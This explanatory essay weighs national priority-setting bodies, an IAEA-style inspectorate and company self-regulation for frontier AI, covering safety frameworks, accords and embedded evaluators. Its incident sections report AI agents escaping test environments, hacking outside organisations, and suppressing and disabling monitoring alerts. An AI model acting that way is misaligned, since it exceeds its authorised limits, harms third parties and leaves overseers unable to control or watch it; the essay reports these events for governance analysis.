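# National priority-setting, international inspection and self-regulation for powerful AI

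## The three arrangements and the terms used to describe them

A handful of companies are trying to build AI systems that match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work. They mostly decide for themselves how to test the systems, what counts as too dangerous and when to stop. This is self-regulation, in which companies write, apply and enforce their own rules, alone or through an industry group. In a halfway form called supervised self-regulation, an industry-funded body makes and enforces the rules but answers to a public authority.

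Governments, scientists and some of the companies have proposed two kinds of public body to replace or supplement self-regulation. One is a national priority-setting body (a commission, council or task force) that decides or recommends what a country should do first about AI but doesn't police companies itself. The other is an international organisation whose inspectors could check what developers and states are doing. It is usually called "an IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

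### The systems, their makers and the risks

A model is the trained software inside an AI product such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago no longer is. Powerful AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work, or is close to doing so. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* (2026) noted that specialists mostly keep the word for future systems.

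American official documents now use "superintelligence" differently. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence"; the text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). The order did not change the legal definition, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026). That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which would include a program that recommends films.

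The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. The group is small because training at this scale takes very large numbers of expensive chips. The US and Chinese governments could reach most of the developers with their own laws, while other countries depend on what those two do. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026) reported that legislators from 36 countries have complained about this dependence, because their hospitals and ministries are adopting systems over whose design and release they have no say.

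Governments give roughly three reasons for treating frontier models as a public risk. The most familiar is misuse, in which somebody uses a model to break into computer networks or to make a chemical or biological weapon.

Loss of human control is a separate concern because it does not require a malicious user. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the working definition that three US agencies gave it in October 2026. In a "control incident", an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The AI system is the source of the incident, whereas in an ordinary cyberattack the computer system is the target. The agencies do not count an outsider tricking the agent with a planted instruction as the primary cause of a control incident. OpenAI's agents had already escaped a test environment that July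 and reached another company's infrastructure, which made the concern less hypothetical.

Another risk is economic disruption, above all the loss of jobs. Hindustan Times linked the American backlash against AI to fears about jobs and electricity prices, and cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails. The poll is evidence of fear rather than of disruption, but elected governments respond to both. For institutions, this risk differs in kind from one like hacking, because testers can find out whether a model is good at hacking but can't learn from the model how many clerks will lose their jobs.

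### Where a rule begins to apply

A rule that covers only frontier models needs a definition of where the frontier starts. One method is to count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a worldwide prohibition on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which they put at around the size of ChatGPT, but it remained a proposal. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and 10,000 such chips would need a little over a day.

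The other method is a capability threshold, a defined level of ability that triggers a rule or a consultation. In a hypothetical example, a rule applies to any model that can complete 50 of 100 simulated break-ins unaided. Real thresholds are rarely this clear. OpenAI rates its models' cybersecurity abilities against levels it calls High and Critical. The US government sets its own threshold for hacking ability through a classified process, so outsiders cannot quote a number.

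A developer knows in advance how much compute a model will use, and an outsider can estimate it from chips and electricity. But compute is a rough guide to danger, because a well-trained small model can outperform a poorly trained large one. Ability is much closer to what people are worried about, but nobody can measure it until there is a model to test. Some legislators use thresholds based on money instead. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would cover systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing and which earned an operator at least $500 million in the prior year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A revenue test like this leaves out models that their developers have not yet sold.

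### Four jobs

Proposals for public bodies often treat four separate jobs as one: setting priorities, making rules, testing models and inspecting sites. A hypothetical example helps to distinguish them.

Suppose a developer plans to start a ninety-day training run on Monday, using 100,000 chips of the speed just mentioned. If the chips average 40% of their top speed, the run will use about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 300 times the cap that Miotti and Wasil wanted. The developer expects the new model to be much better than its current one at writing software, and perhaps at hacking.

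Under pure self-regulation, a company's safety staff compare the plan with the company's own policy, and its executives decide whether the safeguards are good enough. The executives can also rewrite the policy if it would block the plan. Outsiders learn what the company chooses to publish.

A priority-setting body would probably do nothing about this run, since it has no authority over it. Its members might be debating whether the next hundred million dollars should go to securing hospital computers, hiring testers or retraining workers. News of the run may well change their sense of urgency.

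The rule-maker did most of its work earlier, when it specified which runs need notice or permission and what the developer must show. This week an official checks the plan against the threshold and asks for any missing documents. If the law provides for licences, the official grants or refuses one.

An evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer's model team that tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. On Monday the evaluator has nothing new to test, but it can re-test the current model to see how close it is to a threshold and negotiate access to part-trained versions of the next one. Its main work comes months later, in pre-deployment testing, before the developer releases the model to users. Even that may be late, because the best-known incidents of 2026 all happened during testing, before the systems reached any customers, as Biometric Update points out.

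Verification covers all the means by which one party establishes whether another is keeping an agreed rule, including satellite pictures and informants. Inspection is verification by people or instruments with a right of access to a site, its records or its systems. At a data centre, an inspector might count chips, read the power meters and compare the logs with what the developer declared. If states had agreed on pacing (deliberately limiting the speed of some AI development so that safeguards can keep up), the inspector would also check the training run against the agreed limit. None of these checks would show whether the finished model could help somebody make a weapon. If another country suspected that there was a second cluster of chips in an undeclared warehouse, it could ask for a challenge inspection, which is carried out at short notice.

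The separation matters because a body that is good at one of these jobs can be useless at another. Evaluators who find something alarming cannot stop a release unless a rule lets them. A licensing office without inspectors has to rely on the developer's own report of how many chips are running.

Many proposals nonetheless combine the jobs. Miotti and Wasil's Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would enforce the compute cap, certify other regulators and maintain a "kill switch" for emergencies. It would also be the only organisation in the world allowed to build the most advanced systems, making it both regulator and developer. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by a group of leaders, proposes that states explore one institution that would "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are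 crossed". Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, kept the jobs further apart, citing the International Telecommunication Union as a model for technical standards and the IAEA as a model for verification.

Combining jobs can make sense, since a regulator that employs its own testers does not have to wait for anyone else's report. But the four jobs need very different powers, staff and money, so readers of a proposal for "oversight" need to know which of them it covers.

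### The public evaluators that exist

Testing is the only one of the four jobs for which governments already have specialised bodies. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute, which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and its American counterpart, which began under the same name. The American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department.

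Neither began with a legal right to see a model. Developers gave them access by agreement, and in the United States the law still works that way. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability passes the classified threshold. They may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to share the model with other trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that officials finished the detailed framework on 3 August but did not disclose the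 document, the testing metrics or a starting date. In mid-November, MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026) still described the arrangement as voluntary when reporting on a bill that would make the reviews compulsory.

Practice may have moved further than the law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. This is a passing remark in a newsletter, and I would like more evidence for it.

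The government has other ways to put pressure on companies, however. In June 2026 it directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, and Anthropic, which could not check its users' nationality in real time, switched both off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. "Voluntary" accurately describes the testing framework, but it may understate the pressure a company faces when the White House contacts it.

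CAISSI itself is ill-equipped for the job. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* that the centre had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Its director lost the post within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform. Two former officials said anonymously that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politics influence the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money.

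The centre still produces some public work. It helped to write the October guidance on control incidents, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the centre's partnership with the company Scale AI produced a test of models' chemistry risks. But the public cannot learn from either how a given model performed. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered, and the Commerce Department is only consulted. The agency, which works in secret, is now responsible for much of the American testing.

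### From 2023 to autumn 2026

The idea of an international inspectorate is older than most of the bodies just described. The main dates are these:

- May 2023: OpenAI's leaders suggest something like an IAEA for superintelligence.
- June 2023: UN Secretary-General António Guterres expresses support for an AI agency on the IAEA's pattern.
- October 2023: Miotti and Wasil propose MAGIC.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit.
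- August 2025: the UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- 21 September 2026: Finland and Norway launch the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.
- 26 September 2026: Singapore proposes a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards.
- Autumn 2026: President Trump sets up the Super Intelligence Force.
- November and December 2026: members of Congress put forward the American AI Security Act, the MONITOR Act, a draft SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act.

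The UN General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December 2026.

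## What companies have promised and what they have done

Self-regulation is already in use, so it has a track record, unlike an international inspectorate for AI. Most of that record dates from 2026, when the companies made their most detailed joint promises and had their worst accidents.

### How a company regulates itself

Self-regulation starts with a safety framework, a document in which a company lists the dangers it will test for, sets capability thresholds and describes the safeguards it will need at each threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers and found that five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published a framework, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had not. Outsiders can criticise a framework, but the company doesn't need their consent. The thresholds rarely contain numbers, so a critic who thinks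 a model has crossed one often can't prove it. The companies published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, which suggests that the law already has some influence.

Next the company tests its model against the thresholds. Its own staff do most of the testing. It may also invite outside evaluators, who can object only on the terms they agreed to. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) stated at the top of its findings that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing ended only after a period of broad use inside the company. It was the only developer to disclose anything about this timing. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026),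 Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another non-profit, said it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the particular settings of the test.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group advises on whether safeguards are good enough, but the company's leadership can override it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment against the executives' wishes. They also found that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions and that xAI's does not define who makes them.

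Anthropic has built more internal checks than the others. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff could report breaches anonymously to a Responsible Scaling Officer. In April 2026 Anthropic also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. These new powers do not let the Trust stop a release.

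The company then publishes a report on the model, leaving out what it considers sensitive. Employees are most likely to notice a misleading omission, but only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had treated some dissenting staff worse than their policies suggest.

Finally, the company can change the framework without any outsider's permission. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.0 on 24 February and version 3.4 by 8 July. Some of the changes tightened the policy, such as the Trust's new powers, but the company could also loosen it.

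### The promise to pause

Anthropic's February revision, version 3.0, removed the company's best-known commitment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

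Anthropic argued that some of its old commitments made sense only if its competitors matched them, since otherwise it might fall behind and safety would suffer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that several safeguards became recommendations to the whole industry, including a demanding standard for protecting the model from theft. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It also added Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger rather than one model's test results, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its own safety work. By April the company said it had met two of those goals, which were to launch some ambitious research projects and to finish an internal report on data retention.

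The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, saying that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety efforts, but conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the post replied that Anthropic had in fact made that commitment, because the old policy stated clearly when it would pause and did not make the promise depend on other companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now give no weight to any developer's safety commitments.

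The critics seem to be right about the wording, since the original sentence makes no exception for what competitors do. Whether a unilateral pause would have made anyone safer is a separate question that depends on how competitors would have responded.

Other developers have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's framework leaves room to relax requirements if competitors behave differently, Google DeepMind has in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta has weakened its own, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have each said they would support a slowdown or pause. The institute points out that these offers depend on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopping at once on terms each can verify. The offers do not define what would trigger a pause or who would rule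 on a dispute. Nobody today has the access needed to verify such terms, so the offers commit the companies to very little until a verification system exists.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single page of voluntary commitments. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the clauses. Each company undertakes to:

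- run internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that the models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
- work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses the same controls;
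- designate an independent committee of its board to oversee all this and receive the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet to develop common standards. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

This is a reasonable outline of how a large company controls other serious risks, and the duty to prevent unintended hacking responds directly to what had happened that summer. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document creates no common auditor or single method of testing. Each company therefore picks its own auditor and negotiates what the auditor may see. The four clauses do not require anyone to publish the auditor's findings, and a committee of the company's own board must act on them. CNN (2026) reported that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

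### The Paris statement

Six weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron of France convened about fifty political leaders, company executives and researchers, mostly by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the signatories:

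- six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway;
- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia;
- four civil-society organisations: AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

Global News counted Japan among the endorsers, but the Canadian list does not include it. Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reported that Britain, Japan and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting. None of the three countries is among the six signatories. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Accord and the Paris text. Google, Meta and xAI signed only the American document, and no Chinese developer signed either.

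The Paris text goes further than the Accord on sharing information. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. They also agreed to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, including possible losses of control. Developers promised to disclose their systems' known risks, make independent evaluation easier, and build ways to shut a model down. Governments would open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage.

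A repository in a standard format would be useful even without enforcement, because each company now describes its tests in its own way and readers can't easily compare two models. But nobody has to contribute. Libnanews (2026) noted that the French presidency's communiqué gave neither a timetable nor sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text, but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up.

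### Evaluators inside the companies

The promise with the most visible follow-up is to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this promise in a September essay, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same one on 12 September. While ordinary evaluators test a finished model through a connection the company provides, embedded evaluators can read internal records and ask staff why they trained the model as they did, so they may find problems that the company did not think to mention.

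Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to pay Accenture directly for the work. However, evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the company they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

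Its second arrangement was much stronger. In October six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic gave up the right to block what METR publishes. It may request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Few other evaluators have such terms. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system, and those in the bottom tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

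Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that banks get large rotating teams, whereas six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He still preferred the arrangement to nothing. The larger difference is probably that a bank cannot end its examination by withdrawing consent.

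OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four organisations whose terms differ:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, and will publish two reports.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.
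- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

These organisations are competent, and their access is real. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what they can access, which includes source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, and the programme probably satisfies them.

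OpenAI's embedded assessment program does not match what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to speak to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

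Apollo's publication terms are better than METR's were in June. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Before publishing anything it learns from an employee, Apollo must confirm it independently or get OpenAI to attest to it. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but noted that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the main reason for having an embedded evaluator.

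Staff may also hesitate to talk to evaluators, who depend on their candor. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way the dismissals could make other employees less open.

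### What happened during testing

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 prompted most of these promises. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills when hundreds of them got out and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it announced this the next day. Although OpenAI had full access to its own systems, it took about a week to identify an attack that it had launched by accident, and by then the victim had already gone public.

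METR and Redwood Research then investigated with OpenAI's agreement. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that their three researchers had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

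There were other incidents. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had each found a case in which its models went beyond the limits of a test. ITPro lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the company's later admissions. At Anthropic, models meant to be in sealed test environments reached the internet and entered the systems of outside organisations. Anadolu Agency reported in July that there were three such organisations and that the faulty tests dated back to April. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July. The dates do not show whether Anthropic was slow to notice the problem, which would suggest weak monitoring, or slow to disclose it, which would suggest a reluctance to report. An outside inspector would help more with reluctance to report than with weak monitoring.

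California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the complaint alleges that agents gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases that held sensitive health information, and that some gained administrator-level control of critical systems at OpenAI itself. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds the claim that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents were escaping. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified.

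### Disclosures and pauses

In the companies' defense, much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from their own disclosures. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and promised tighter controls on agents and more isolated test environments. In October it reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. Bonta cites that report against OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), so the company's disclosure gave him more material to use against it.

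OpenAI also accepted commercial costs. In August it said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it announced a wider pause after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits during internal tests. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests and some of its riskier training for several weeks.

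These decisions are the best evidence that self-regulation can restrain a company, since delaying a flagship model is expensive and OpenAI's own tests had found the fault. However, the training pauses came after something had gone wrong. In each case the company alone decided how much to stop and when to start again, so its rivals could not tell whether it had stopped.

### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest independent attempt to score the developers. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from outside testing to protection for whistleblowers. They used public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They graded against fixed standards, but the indicators had no fixed weights. The institute converted the grades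 to a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A, averaged the experts' grades in each area, and then averaged the areas.

| Developer | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
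| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

"Existential safety" means readiness to control systems that match or exceed human abilities. In the text of the index, OpenAI gets a C+ overall, but its score is just below the 2.3 required for that grade. Of the eight companies in both editions, four got worse and only Meta improved.

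The gaps between companies are probably more reliable than the exact grades. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and one of its indicators records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is a policy position rather than a safety practice. Companies that publish little score badly even if they do more in private. The institute says it cannot verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so the index is not an audit of compliance. The reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment using evidence up to 3 June, five weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

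## Arguments for and against relying on self-regulation

People in this debate disagree over whether companies' own rules are enough or whether an outside body needs the power to check and compel them. Hardly anyone wants companies to stop testing their own models.

The US administration is the most powerful defender of relying on companies to regulate themselves. Its new AI task force says it will let the industry lead on safety and risk management, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. Vinh Nguyen, who wrote that article and is a former National Security Agency chief AI officer, also thinks self-regulation can work, but only if others help define safety. In September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, noting that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns, ETV Bharat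 reported. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, opposes a slowdown and distrusts rules that large firms help write, but he is scathing about the companies' security.

The case for self-regulation rests on several separate claims. Some are much stronger than others, and its supporters would not all agree on them.

### What the companies know

A developer has the model, the training records and the people who built it, while the government mostly lacks all three. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026), a coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI, argued that the US government "has a limited view into the advanced capabilities of frontier AI models". The coalition wanted an investigation supported by independent auditors. But the government's limited view is also an argument for self-regulation, because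 officials who can't see the models will probably write poor rules for them.

However, a company can know its model well without knowing how to contain it. Yann LeCun said in an interview that the test environments were "leaky and horribly designed" and that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Australia's ABC that basic measures, such as disconnecting the test environment and giving the agents fewer permissions, could have prevented some of the breaches (Arab 48). Many people outside AI companies understand those measures.

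Nguyen raises a different objection, that companies shouldn't decide alone what to measure. He expects them to focus on whether AI can automate its own development, how good it is at hacking, biology and chemistry, and whether people can control it. Security officials would also want to know whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil society groups would want to know whether it leaks personal information. He would let the industry write standards but have a national laboratory and public-interest groups help choose the priorities. This would still draw on the companies' expertise, since they would do most of the technical work.

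### Rules that keep up

One argument for self-regulation is that a company can change a rule in a week, while a legislature may need years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow compared with AI, noting that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. However, he wants regulation and does not present this mismatch in speed as a reason to do without it.

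Law can also lock in a bad test. Suppose a law passed in 2023 had required every developer to show that its chatbot refused 1,000 dangerous questions. That test would have measured only what a system said to users. The agents that escaped in July 2026 caused trouble through what they did on a network, so they might well have passed, and their developer would then have been certified.

The usual reply is that a law doesn't need to contain the test. It can require developers to report every escape, for example, and leave a regulator to revise the technical standards. Broad duties become outdated more slowly than detailed tests. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the bloc's AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. She has an obvious interest in saying so.

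A company can loosen its rules as quickly as it can tighten them, so fast revision is an advantage only if outsiders have some reason to trust the company to change them for the better.

### Small firms and captured rules

Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed. Hiring twenty people to fill in forms is feasible for a company with thousands of employees but not for one with thirty. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would therefore protect Anthropic and the other established developers from newcomers. LeCun has the same worry, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*.

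Economists call the general problem regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry as a rule acquires regulation and has it designed mainly for its own benefit. The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cites Stigler in response to President Trump, who had asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. On Stigler's account, leaders often seek regulation because they expect it to hurt others more than themselves.

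Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects the charge of regulatory capture, arguing that slowing down would cost the large companies enormous sums, the Bulgarian newspaper Standart reported. This is only a partial answer, because a slowdown could be expensive for the leading companies and still preserve their lead. Legislators can better address the concern by exempting small firms, as the AI Kill Switch Act's revenue test would. A revenue test works less well for a company that gives away a powerful model and earns little from it.

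Regulatory capture is an odd argument for self-regulation, because companies strong enough to bend a regulator's rules to their advantage can also write self-serving rules when there is no regulator. A standards group made up of six large companies could also shut out newcomers.

Self-regulation also faces a legal difficulty, because competitors who agree to limit their output or slow their product development may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei has asked for a waiver so that developers in democratic countries can agree on limits. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Whatever the motive, coordination that needs the government's permission is not an alternative to government involvement.

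### Reputation and liability

A developer that causes a disaster can expect to lose customers and face lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the Hugging Face attack the "responsibility of OpenAI management", as Forlini reports, and California has since sued. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is what one would expect if the company cares about such consequences.

Liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent harm that exceeds its worth, because it can't lose more than it has. Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $10 billion because it can lose at most $1 trillion. It would therefore refuse to spend $30 billion on a precaution that removed the danger,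 even though this would prevent $100 billion of expected damage. Its expected loss would be lower still if victims might be unable to prove who harmed them.

Reputation was central to Anthropic's strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the hope of a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety because it also pays commercially. He now thinks this isn't enough and that developers must improve their models more slowly. He also warns that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. His opinion deserves some weight because he is the best-known advocate of competing on safety.

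Even if Amodei is right about the race to the bottom, it doesn't follow that he should design the remedy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about the race to the bottom but notes that his company, Anthropic, is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf thinks people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

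### Two games between developers

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This pressure is the main argument against relying on self-regulation, because it applies even to companies whose leaders want to be careful.

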